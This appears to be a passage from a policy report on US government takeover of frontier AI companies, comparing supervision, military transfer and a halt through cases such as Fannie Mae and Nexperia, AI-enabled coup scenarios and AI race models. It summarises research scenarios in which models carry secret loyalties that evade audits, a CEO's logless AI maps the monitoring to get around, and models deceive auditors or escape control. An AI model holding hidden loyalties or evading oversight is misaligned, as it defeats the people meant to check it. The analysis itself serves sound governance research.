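The agency began to use its powers much more forcefully in 2025. That March it removed eight of Fannie Mae's directors, and the agency's new head, Bill Pulte, became chairman. The board authorised him to act alone on its behalf on everything except the audit committee's work. The chief executive left in October, and the company did not expect her acting successor to join the board. In January 2026 President Trump announced that his representatives would buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds, and Pulte said the two companies had the cash to do it, according to Fox Business' *Trump housing plan could bring 'big win' for Americans, Pulte says* (2026). Executives who have some freedom to act under one agency director may have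 very little under the next, even if the law does not change.

The government intended the conservatorship to be temporary. In June, Delouya (2026) reported in *Trump administration's plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie faces* that it was still in force almost 18 years later and that efforts to end it appeared to have stalled. The conservatorship has no end date, and except through a forced receivership, neither Fannie Mae nor FHFA may end it without the Treasury's consent.

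### Proxy boards at defence contractors

When a foreign company owns an American firm that does classified work, the US government may require the owner to give up control. Under a proxy agreement, the owner keeps its shares but gives its voting rights to proxy holders. According to the US Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments* (FOCI means foreign ownership, control or influence), proxy holders must be US citizens who live in the country, are eligible for a security clearance and have no earlier connection to the firm or its owner. They are usually retired military or civilian defence personnel, according to FindLaw's *Foreign Acquisitions of Defense Contractors*. An archived version of *FOCI Mitigation Instruments* says they hold every management power except over a short list of matters, such as filing for bankruptcy.

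Under a proxy board, the owner becomes the figurehead, while the chief executive may keep the job and a good deal of discretion. The government doesn't take control either, since the proxy holders are private citizens. For this to become supervised operation, the government would also need the right to overrule them.

The rules require the firm to be a viable business without its foreign shareholder, and an AI company might not meet that condition. Suppose a developer rents all its chips from the cloud company that owns most of its shares. Proxy holders could take away the owner's votes, but the owner could still slow or stop training by limiting the supply of chips. The proxy holders would have the formal authority to move compute, but the owner could prevent them from doing it.

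The US government often limits a foreign owner's control without excluding the owner from management. Three of its five standard methods work this way, according to the National Law Review's *Foreign Buyers Do Make a Difference*. Officials have mostly reviewed foreign ownership at firms with classified contracts, though Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense Contractors Must Disclose Thy Owner* describes a change that could extend these reviews to commercial suppliers.

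### Nexperia

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952, because he believed Zhang was improperly moving money, technology and knowledge abroad, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). For a year, Nexperia would need the government's permission to relocate parts of the company, dismiss executives or make certain other decisions, NL Times reported.

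The order gave the minister a veto but did not make Zhang a figurehead, because Zhang could still run everything it did not cover. The veto also worked only if the minister heard about plans in time. Zhang's lawyer later told a court that Nexperia had explored selling its European factories, in a plan called Project Rainbow, and that nobody had told the other executives, according to IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026).

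The Enterprise Chamber, a company court in Amsterdam, went further than the minister. After some of Nexperia's board members complained, it suspended Zhang on October 7, appointed a temporary director with the final say and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. The owner kept one share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and see shareholder information, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

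China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips from its Chinese plant that month, and Honda and other carmakers had to stop some production. The minister suspended his order on November 19, after talks with Beijing, but the court's measures stayed in place. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation and kept Zhang suspended.

By then the company had split in two. Headquarters said its Chinese unit ignored instructions, and the Chinese unit said headquarters had stopped sending it the silicon wafers it needed, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. In October headquarters complained it could not get financial information about its Chinese subsidiaries, Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reported. The court-appointed officials have since said that Wingtech in effect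 controls those subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Zhang is no longer chief executive, but Wingtech, which he controls, still seems to make the decisions in China.

On November 11, 2026, the court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech says it faces fines of up to €300 million but plans to appeal, and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China. It is also seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and others for carrying out the Dutch measures, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). The people in Nijmegen who hold all the formal powers have been unable to use them in China for a year.

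### Why a government might want figureheads

The best reason to let a chief executive keep the title is staff loyalty. Researchers may quit if a popular leader leaves, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, so keeping that leader in office might keep them on the project. But they would probably notice within weeks that their chief executive no longer decided anything. Some would stay for the work or their colleagues, while those who had stayed for the chief executive might feel deceived.

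Reassuring investors is a weaker reason to keep a chief executive. In 2008, central banks and investors around the world held Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's debt, and U.S. officials badly wanted to avoid a panic, but they replaced both chief executives anyway. To reassure investors, the Treasury announced that it would provide enough money to keep each company's net worth positive, and Fannie Mae alone has since drawn $119.8 billion. Investors still buy Fannie Mae's securities, even though it tells them that they cannot vote and that a government agency makes its largest decisions. A listed AI company would probably have to disclose a similar change of control, so a government could not easily use a figurehead to hide the change from shareholders.

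Customers abroad might be more comfortable buying from a familiar company than from the US government. A French hospital could keep using a model if its contract, support staff and chief executive stayed the same. But the hospital would worry most about whether American officials could read its data or cut off its access, and keeping the same company and chief executive would not prevent either. If the hospital later learned that the government was making the company's decisions, it would have reason to distrust the company as well as the government.

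The last reason is deniability. Officials could order the company to withdraw an unpopular model or dismiss an awkward researcher, and let the chief executive announce it as a business decision. They might also want to hide a takeover from a rival state. Deniability works only if outsiders believe the chief executive still decides, so it is the one benefit a government would lose completely by disclosing the arrangement.

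### What it costs

The public may not be able to tell who is responsible. In August 2026 Fannie Mae lost at least ten senior staff. Asianet Newsable's *FNMA Faces Senior Leadership Shake-Up* reported that the company had let them go, while the headline of National Mortgage News' *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from Fannie Mae* (2026) attributed the dismissals to the government. Both descriptions are defensible, because Fannie Mae's chairman also heads the agency that controls it. There was confusion at Nexperia too, which had to deny rumours that Zhang had returned as chief executive and explain that the minister's order and the court's ruling were separate. If a model from a supervised AI company caused a disaster, voters would need to know whether to blame an executive or a president.

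Staff may also follow the old leader against the state. Nexperia is the closest example, but its Chinese managers may have had little choice, because they were also subject to Chinese courts and a Chinese owner. An engineer at an AI company could do more harm with less effort by hiding a copy of the weights for a chief executive they trusted, and an executive with secretly loyal AI systems might not need the engineer. A government gains most from keeping a chief executive when the staff are devoted to that person, but their devotion also makes keeping the chief executive dangerous. A short handover, like the one in 2008, keeps some of the benefit with less risk, especially if the researchers already respect the successor.

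A government that controls a company may also avoid constitutional claims over what the company does. A contractor named Herron said that Fannie Mae had ended her work because she reported gross waste in government mortgage programmes. The D.C. Circuit rejected her constitutional claim in 2017, ruling that Fannie Mae was not part of the government. The law requires permanent government control, and FHFA's control, then in its ninth year, did not qualify (Justia, *Herron v. Fannie Mae*, 2017). Four years later, another appeals court used similar reasoning to reject constitutional claims against both Fannie Mae and FHFA by Rhode Island homeowners whose houses Fannie Mae had sold without a court hearing (Justia, *Montilla v. Federal National Mortgage Ass'n*, 2021).

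A company counts as part of the government in constitutional cases only if the government created it by a special law to serve public aims and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors, according to The WBK Firm's *1st Circuit Holds Fannie and Freddie Are Not Government Actors*. No special law created OpenAI or Anthropic, so a user whom a supervised developer cut off for political reasons would probably lose a constitutional claim against the company. The user could still sue the officials for coercing the company, as the Supreme Court allowed in *NRA v. Vullo*, a 2024 free-speech case. But the user would need proof that an official gave the order, which is harder to find when the chief executive is a figurehead.

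Congress could close most of this gap in the law authorising a takeover. It could make any decision that an official makes or approves legally the government's own. It could also require the company to publish a list of who decides what, as Fannie Mae already does in its annual report, so that people don't assume a chief executive who still gives interviews is in charge.

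## Which arrangement makes a seizure of power easiest

Whoever has the final say over a superintelligence could use it to seize power, and a government takeover changes who that person is. Giving it to the military would probably make a seizure easiest, especially if the government also merged the developers into one project. Supervising several companies is safer, because more people would have to go along with a seizure. A halt stops anyone from building a stronger system but leaves somebody in charge of the strongest existing ones. If the government left the companies alone, a chief executive could seize power before any official noticed.

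In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group takes over a country using advanced AI instead of human supporters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects, and that even established democracies are at risk. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

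### Why rulers have needed other people

Every ruler depends on soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and on workers to produce something the state can tax. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something much worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

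AI could make such refusals irrelevant. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but is giving his own view, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that political power has always rested on the cooperation of huge numbers of people. If machines did the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres produced most of the tax revenue, a government could keep holding elections while ignoring the voters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that a government that treats people too badly may lose its own forces, because soldiers and police, unlike robots, come from the population they control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned that repression by AI needs far fewer people and that democracies could slide into it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'*.

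A plotter wouldn't need to automate a whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

One objection is that AI systems need people too. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* argues that a ruler who replaced officials with AI would depend on the few engineers who maintained it. They could delay a warning or change what the ruler sees, and the ruler would lack the technical knowledge to catch them. The article calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman imperial guard, which once sold the throne. Russia excused IT workers from mobilisation in 2022, which suggests it already worries about losing such people.

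This objection gives reason to doubt that an AI dictatorship would be stable. It gives less reason to doubt that a coup could happen, because engineers with that much power could stage one themselves. The objection also weakens as AI does more of the engineering.

### Systems that obey one leader

A developer can train a model to be loyal and then run a million copies of it, without having to earn that loyalty as a leader of people would. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country that rushes to replace soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. When he gives an illegal order, the robots carry it out.

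This story is more believable because nobody in it had to be planning a coup when the robots were designed. It is also hard to say what the robots should have done. A machine that refuses every order it considers unlawful might refuse a lawful one in battle, and in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is.

If the military took over development, it would both train the models and use them as weapons, and everyone who could object would answer to the president. A general who disliked an instruction about the models' loyalties could resign, but the president could appoint another. If the companies kept operating under supervision, civilian employees would write the rules that the models follow. Officials could overrule them, but the employees could talk to journalists or Congress, and a president would need at least some of them to do the work.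 A halt carries the least risk of a seizure of power, provided it also covers the armed forces, because today's models can't replace an army and nobody would be training better ones.

### Loyalties that nobody can see

A model has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its users or the public while quietly advancing one person's interests. Once AI systems do most of the research, a project's leader could order them to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and eventually to systems the armed forces buy. Researchers have built models with a narrow loyalty of this kind and found that audits without inside access can miss it, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026).

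Davidson and colleagues illustrate the danger of a seizure of power with a centralized government project, not a company. In their fictional scenario, the United States puts a scientist called Nathan Reeves in charge of all frontier development in 2030. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has them make every new model secretly loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing, because the project's AI has become far better than theirs. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends the army's robots to surround the White House.

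Reeves succeeds because nobody outside the project can check its work. Giving development to the military could easily produce the same situation. The auditors would need clearances and might answer to the same commander as the researchers. If the government had merged all the developers, the only AI capable of inspecting the models would come from the project itself. Supervising the companies avoids this only if at least two remain to inspect each other's models.

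A halt is the best time to look for secret loyalties, because auditors can improve their methods while the models stay the same. But whoever holds the weights could still tamper with them, since adjusting a finished model takes far fewer chips than training a new one. To detect tampering, several agencies could each keep a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights, and recalculate it later to see whether the weights had changed. This wouldn't reveal a loyalty that was already present when the code was first calculated.

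### Access that others lack

A leader with much better AI than everyone else may not need loyal robots. In another of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a head of state centralizes AI development for security reasons and keeps the best systems for personal use. The systems write messages that win elections by landslides and find legal grounds to prosecute opponents. They also attack the country's infrastructure and make a foreign power look responsible. The head of state declares an emergency and eventually dissolves the legislature.

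Access to the best models could narrow if rising costs or a government merger left fewer frontier projects, or if each project let fewer of its own people use its best models. As models become more dangerous, security staff will have good reasons to restrict them, but a president or chief executive can demand an exception. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if the United States built a superintelligence, the survival of liberal democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of the few people who controlled it.

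Under a military transfer, very few people would have to agree to an abuse. A president could ask for private, unrecorded access on national security grounds, and perhaps one commander and a handful of technicians would have to agree. Under supervision, company engineers would normally run the systems and keep the logs, so more people would know about an abuse. Customers would also still have fairly good models, which would narrow the gap between officials and everyone else. But officials could reserve the best models for themselves, and an executive might help them in return for favours.

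The risk of a power seizure under a halt depends heavily on whether the public can keep using today's models. If it can, the people guarding the locked weights have only a small advantage. If officials instead order every advanced model in the country switched off and one agency keeps the copies, that agency would have abilities that everyone else had just lost, and data centres full of idle chips to run the models on. A government could reduce this risk by giving one agency the weights and another the chips, since neither is much use alone.

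### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, Forethought, 2024) examines whether the West should merge its frontier AI developers, and how that would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, which tempts each to neglect safety. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can compete too, and a government could slow separate companies through regulation. Competition also gives companies a reason to expose the flaws in each other's models. Hadshar and Davidson could not tell whether a merger would make the race with China better or worse.

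A single project would have fewer systems to secure than several separate companies, and more money to secure them with, but it would also be a more tempting target. If the government added a lot of money and staff, the project could end up with more people and buildings to protect than the companies had combined.

Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a merger would concentrate power. It would remove rivals with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, along with the commercial pressure to sell good models to the public. It would also tie the project more closely to the government, partly because a president can pay more attention to one project than to several. Officials could try to copy the effects of competition, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But they could reverse that policy whenever they liked, whereas competing companies have to sell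 their products to survive. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no convincing answer to what would stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once it had become hugely powerful.

They concluded that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but stressed how uncertain they were. They thought the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They said they could be wrong if a government can secure one project but not several, or if regulation would fail to slow the companies down. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and people who put it much higher may reasonably accept more risk of a coup to reduce it.

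The best reply to defenders of several projects is that every extra project adds risk. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of building an AI that permanently escapes human control. With three projects, and if the chances are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. The same calculation applies to theft. If spies have a 50 percent chance of stealing from a merged project but only a one-in-three chance of stealing from each of three companies, their chance of stealing from at least one company is still about 70 percent. Defenders can answer that one careful company might find a safety method that all the companies could use, but this helps only if that company shares the method and the others adopt it in time.

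Having several projects protects the public less after a state takeover than in an ordinary market. The companies could still examine each other's models, but the same officials would have final authority over every company and could give them all the same order. A law authorising a takeover could preserve some independence by giving each company a right, which officials could not overrule, to inspect its rivals' models and report to Congress.

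Hadshar and Davidson also suggest a compromise in which a central project does only the initial training and safety testing, and must share models nearly as capable as its best with several private companies. This would keep the most dangerous step in one place without giving one organisation control of every use. The central project would still have the newest model before anyone else, so someone would have to monitor what the project did in the meantime.

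### The first project as a world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider a more extreme outcome, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice without anyone having planned it. Suppose developers learn how to give an AI the aims they intend. The project must then decide who has final authority over the AI, and the obvious choice is its own board. If the AI rapidly improves itself into a superintelligence, the board might be able to automate the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. The board could choose to share this power, but nobody could force it to.

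The argument depends on how quickly AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. It fails if rivals catch up within a few months. MacAskill and Hadshar don't claim to know what will happen, but they think nobody can rule out progress fast enough for the argument to hold.

They consider a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has an army and can step in. A state project has no such check at home, and foreign threats to go to war or withhold chipmaking equipment might not be enough to stop it. They would still prefer a government to lead the project, because company boards were not designed to hold political power and a company's AI would probably obey the chief executive.

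Their preferred project would belong to a coalition of democracies, so that if one government became authoritarian, the others could resist it. The agreement would expire after some years, and the members would then negotiate a better one with AI's help. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because otherwise a country could create millions of digital citizens and outvote the rest. They don't insist on including the whole world, because going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, and then including everyone on Earth multiplies it by only about eighty.

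They hold these views weakly and apply them only to a world where the first project could become this powerful. Hadshar helped write both this note and the argument against a merger. The two can be compatible, because governments could lead one project without closing the others, but they are still in tension, since a project could become a world government only by leaving its rivals far behind. Neither a military transfer nor supervision by the US government alone would meet the note's standard. Belfield's allied partnership comes closer, but the US government would still make its final decisions.

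### If the government leaves the companies alone

A chief executive, whom voters can't remove, could also seize power. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner 2025, AI Futures Project) retells *AI 2027* with an ambitious CEO at OpenBrain, its fictional AI developer. In July 2027, he fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a version of the company's AI that refuses nothing and keeps no logs, and he asks it whether he could make all the company's models secretly loyal to him. It lists the monitoring systems that stand in the way. He pretends to be investigating spies, and a few obedient employees give him the permissions he lacks. Copies of the AI then retrain the company's models without any human engineers.

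The president soon creates an oversight committee and takes away the chief executive's special access, but the chief executive already effectively controls the models. The models help persuade the president to shut down the competing American projects. Suspicious rivals demand an audit, and the models pass it. The armed forces then ask the models to help build autonomous weapons. By the end, the chief executive makes all the important decisions, with the president as a figurehead.

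Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2 to 20 percent, if AI does not take over by itself first. Kastner adds that the chance is higher if small groups are counted too. The scenario assumes that developers can give AI the aims they want, but that nobody can check what aims it actually has. Kastner admits that these assumptions are in tension. A chief executive couldn't be sure the AI was loyal to him either, which might deter some from trying to seize power.

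The scenario also requires one company to be far ahead and its leader to want absolute power. Kastner presents it as one of a few plausible stories that seem about equally likely. In an online discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one participant objected that people losing that much power would notice. The reply was that the AI in the story is superhumanly good at politics. A superintelligence might be, but the same reply could be made to almost any objection, so it does little to show that the takeover would go unnoticed.

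A more recent estimate, in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), gives about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader account for less, about 8 percentage points, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. These numbers come from gut feeling and a simple model that also rests on gut feeling, so the ranking of these routes matters more than the exact figures.

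If that order is right, a government takeover of development could reduce the smaller risk by increasing the larger one. One of the two largest routes on nonplus's list is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company, and supervising the companies would bring the two into regular contact. The other is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, which a long halt in one country might make more likely.

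Kastner's oversight committee fails because it arrives after the chief executive has changed the models. A military transfer at that point would have given the armed forces the same altered models. A government that takes over late should therefore treat every model it receives as suspect. Kastner also thinks a coup by a chief executive is less likely if the government coordinates a slowdown, because officials would be watching what happened inside the companies.

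### Safeguards, and which of them would last

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether anyone can challenge and correct the people in charge. The most useful safeguards give other people the means to do that.

Sharing access to AI is the most direct safeguard, but how widely to share it depends on what the AI can do. Davidson and colleagues would give the public access to AI that is skilled at strategy and analysis where possible, and otherwise give it to all the main political parties. AI that is skilled at hacking should go first to the people who defend important systems. Employees and auditors need access to the models that do AI research, so that they can detect any secret loyalties built into new AI systems. Few people should have AI that designs weapons, and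 several government bodies should monitor how they use it.

Authority can also be split. Large groups of autonomous weapons could require approval from several people before acting, or each officer could command only a few weapons. The armed forces could buy from suppliers that use different developers' AI, so that one compromised model could not control all their systems. Inside a project, separate teams could handle separate stages of training, and even the most senior people could be barred from using an unmonitored model.

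Auditors who look for hidden loyalties need the weights, the training data and preferably the code. Under rules on lawful use, models would be trained to refuse to follow illegal orders, help disable security or work for a politician's private benefit. A project could also report to legislators and courts. Forethought's policy ideas include logging all government use of AI as official records, letting whistleblowers in secret programmes speak to Congress, and giving Congress's auditors more staff to examine national security uses.

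| Safeguard | Under military secrecy | Under company supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Shared access | Mostly lost, except for cleared people in Congress and other agencies | Survives for approved models; officials may keep the best |
| Split authority | Survives if a statute requires several approvals | Weakened, unless the company may refuse some orders |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Survive if cleared auditors answer to a separate agency | Survive, and rival companies can help |
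| Rules on lawful use | Survive on paper, but few people could see a breach | Survive, and company staff could report a breach |
| Reports to legislators and courts | Closed hearings and secret courts only | Public reports and ordinary lawsuits as well |

Split authority suits the armed forces better than the other safeguards do, because the armed forces already require two people for their most sensitive nuclear tasks. It is harder to combine with supervision, because Davidson and colleagues want both the company and the government to be able to veto especially dangerous projects, and under full supervision the company has no veto. A government could make a narrow exception under which officials could overrule a company on when to train a model but not on whether the model should help someone evade the law.

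Supervising the companies also does little about what happens after the government receives a model. Government contracts often forbid the company to keep any data, so it can't see what its model is doing. The only specific US policy on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon could withdraw at any time. Congress could write stronger limits into the defence bill it has to pass every year.

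A determined president could still dismantle many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that removing some of them requires other people's consent, and that many leaders who would never plan a coup might take an easy opportunity. This argument is less persuasive for someone like Reeves than for ordinary politicians. The safeguards would also have to exist before the takeover. Officials designing a project during a crisis will probably use whatever plan is available, so Forethought wants somebody to draft one in advance that includes a board drawn from several institutions, compulsory outside audits and an expiry date.

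## How rival states would respond to each choice

After a takeover, a foreign government will want to know what the United States could do with superintelligence, and how soon. It has little reason to care whether the takeover protects American voters from a coup. China's response matters most to the United States because Chinese companies build the closest rivals to the leading American models.

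### What Beijing might conclude

Chinese officials could read an American halt as proof that the United States fears losing control of AI, which might persuade them to stop too. They could also see a chance to catch up, or suspect a trick, as Soviet weapons scientists did when Nixon gave up biological weapons. The history of nuclear testing suggests that timing matters. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped his country's tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed this as propaganda and kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. Gorbachev tried again in October 1991, when the Cold War was ending and both sides had less use for new warheads. This time the United States stopped within a year, though China went on testing until 1996.

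A military transfer would be the hardest choice to present as harmless. The best American models would leave the market and come under a general's control. The president could say that the army was only guarding the weights, but Beijing would have difficulty distinguishing that from preparations for a cyberattack.

Supervised companies would look less threatening, though probably not by much. Chinese officials know from their own industry how a government can direct companies it doesn't own, and they would assume that the American government could use anything the companies built. But the officials could see more of the work, because the companies would still sell products that foreigners could test, and their staff would still talk to outsiders.

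All this assumes that Beijing thinks about superintelligence the way many Americans do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds no clear sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to build it first. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* similarly describes AI in Chinese policy as a means to economic strength, with no single end point. But in 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might start racing because Americans keep saying it already is. A takeover that the president presented as a way to beat China would make that more likely, whichever option followed.

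### Why a small lead makes people careless

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

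A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The last variable, μ, is the highest capability a team can have. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

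Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and sets its safety level at s. To overtake, the follower must set its own safety level more than Δ below s, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the fraction of the value the follower loses when the leader wins instead. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

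If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. The follower could overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, and it does equally well by letting the leader win, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the lead shrinks to 0.2 and enmity stays the same, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.4 to keep the follower from trying to overtake, and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent.

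A takeover could also change the number of teams, n. If no team knows how capable any team is, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ at 1, enmity (e) at 0.5, and five American developers racing one Chinese project, each team chooses a safety level of 1/(0.5 × 6), or a third, so the chance of disaster is 67 percent. If the government merges the five American developers, two teams remain and both choose total safety. But if the merger frightens China so much that enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. In this example, the merger still lowers the risk, but the rise in enmity removes most of the benefit.

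The precise percentages mean little, partly because the model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, whether they are OpenAI and Google or Washington and Beijing. The model's most surprising result is that more information can make disaster more likely. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows anyone's capability and 67 percent if everybody does, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts corners. Openness could therefore make a race more dangerous, though the two sides would need it to agree to stop.

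### When one side can stop by order

In this model every team must keep racing. A government that controls its whole industry can leave the race, and the results then change.

If the United States stopped for good, the Chinese project would have no competitor, and in the model it would take every precaution. The United States would then get 1 − e, which is 0.5 in the two-team example. Racing with a lead of 0.2 would be worth 0.4, so the United States would do better to drop out. With a lead of 0.4, racing would be worth 0.8, and it would do better to stay in. In the model, therefore, a country that is ahead has more to gain by stopping when its lead is small.

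That result depends on China using its freedom to be careful. It also depends on the model's assumption that any team that goes slowly enough is certain to avoid disaster. Most people who want a halt think nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely at any speed. Each team in the model also chooses only once, whereas a government could stop for three months, see what China did and then decide whether to restart.

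Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give two states a choice between racing, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and pausing. The cost of losing control, C, can exceed the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. Suppose the winner takes everything, and the leader would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both made the same choice. Their formulas then give three ranges:

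- if C is below about 1.4, both states race;
- if C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races;
- if C is above about 3.6, both pause.

In the middle range of C, the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", and opponents of a one-sided halt fear it. The researchers think governments are moving towards the higher values of C because experts and the public have become more worried since 2023. But their evidence is mostly Western, and the model gives both states the same C. If Chinese leaders were less worried than American ones, subversion would be more likely than these figures suggest.

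The model's definition of a pause is also a problem, because a state that pauses can still win the race. Such a state has slowed down to be as safe as possible but hasn't really stopped, which is closer to strict supervision of the companies than to a halt.

### The Manhattan Trap

The usual argument for racing rests on the assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even nuclear weapons, and that other governments know this and will act to protect themselves. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they make racing a mistake.

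If superintelligence could cancel out China's nuclear weapons, a rational Chinese government would see an American project to build it as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which states that were falling behind regularly resorted to force.

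The United States could escape this danger in three ways, but none of them supports racing. If China didn't realise what superintelligence could do, it wouldn't be racing. The United States might try to keep its project secret, but the data centres are too big to hide. If China expected to win, the race would be close, and the Americans would have no time to spare for safety.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, and AI is hardest to control when it improves that quickly. An AI able to defeat every army would be a catastrophe if it escaped. The third danger is that whoever controlled such a system could dominate the United States as well as its enemies, which might destroy the democracy that the advantage was meant to protect.

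Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only out of distrust. In their illustrative table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back whenever p is above one in nine. Inspectors could miss a good deal and still provide that much confidence. However, this threshold depends heavily on the value of 10 for mutual restraint. If a government expected such large benefits from superintelligence that it valued mutual restraint at only 3, it should hold back only when p is above one half.

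The paper describes a case in which racing is rational. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will go ahead. An agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, a stricter threshold than one in nine.

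The two assumptions are also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. That would make an attack less likely, but it would also make governments slow to notice the risk of losing control. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, expects countermeasures to protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. If Fearon is right, there is less reason to fear war over AI, but also much less reason to race. People who want to race therefore can't easily use this reply, so I think the argument is stronger against them than against anyone else.

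A military transfer fits the trap most closely of the three options, because rivals would take it as a sign that the American government also expects a decisive advantage. A supervised project would send the same signal if officials described it as a race for dominance.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think rivals would stop a bid for dominance without any treaty. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Their argument has four premises:

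1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it.
2. The state could find out about the project before it succeeded.
3. It could disable the project at a price it was willing to pay.
4. The rival would know this and could not protect itself.

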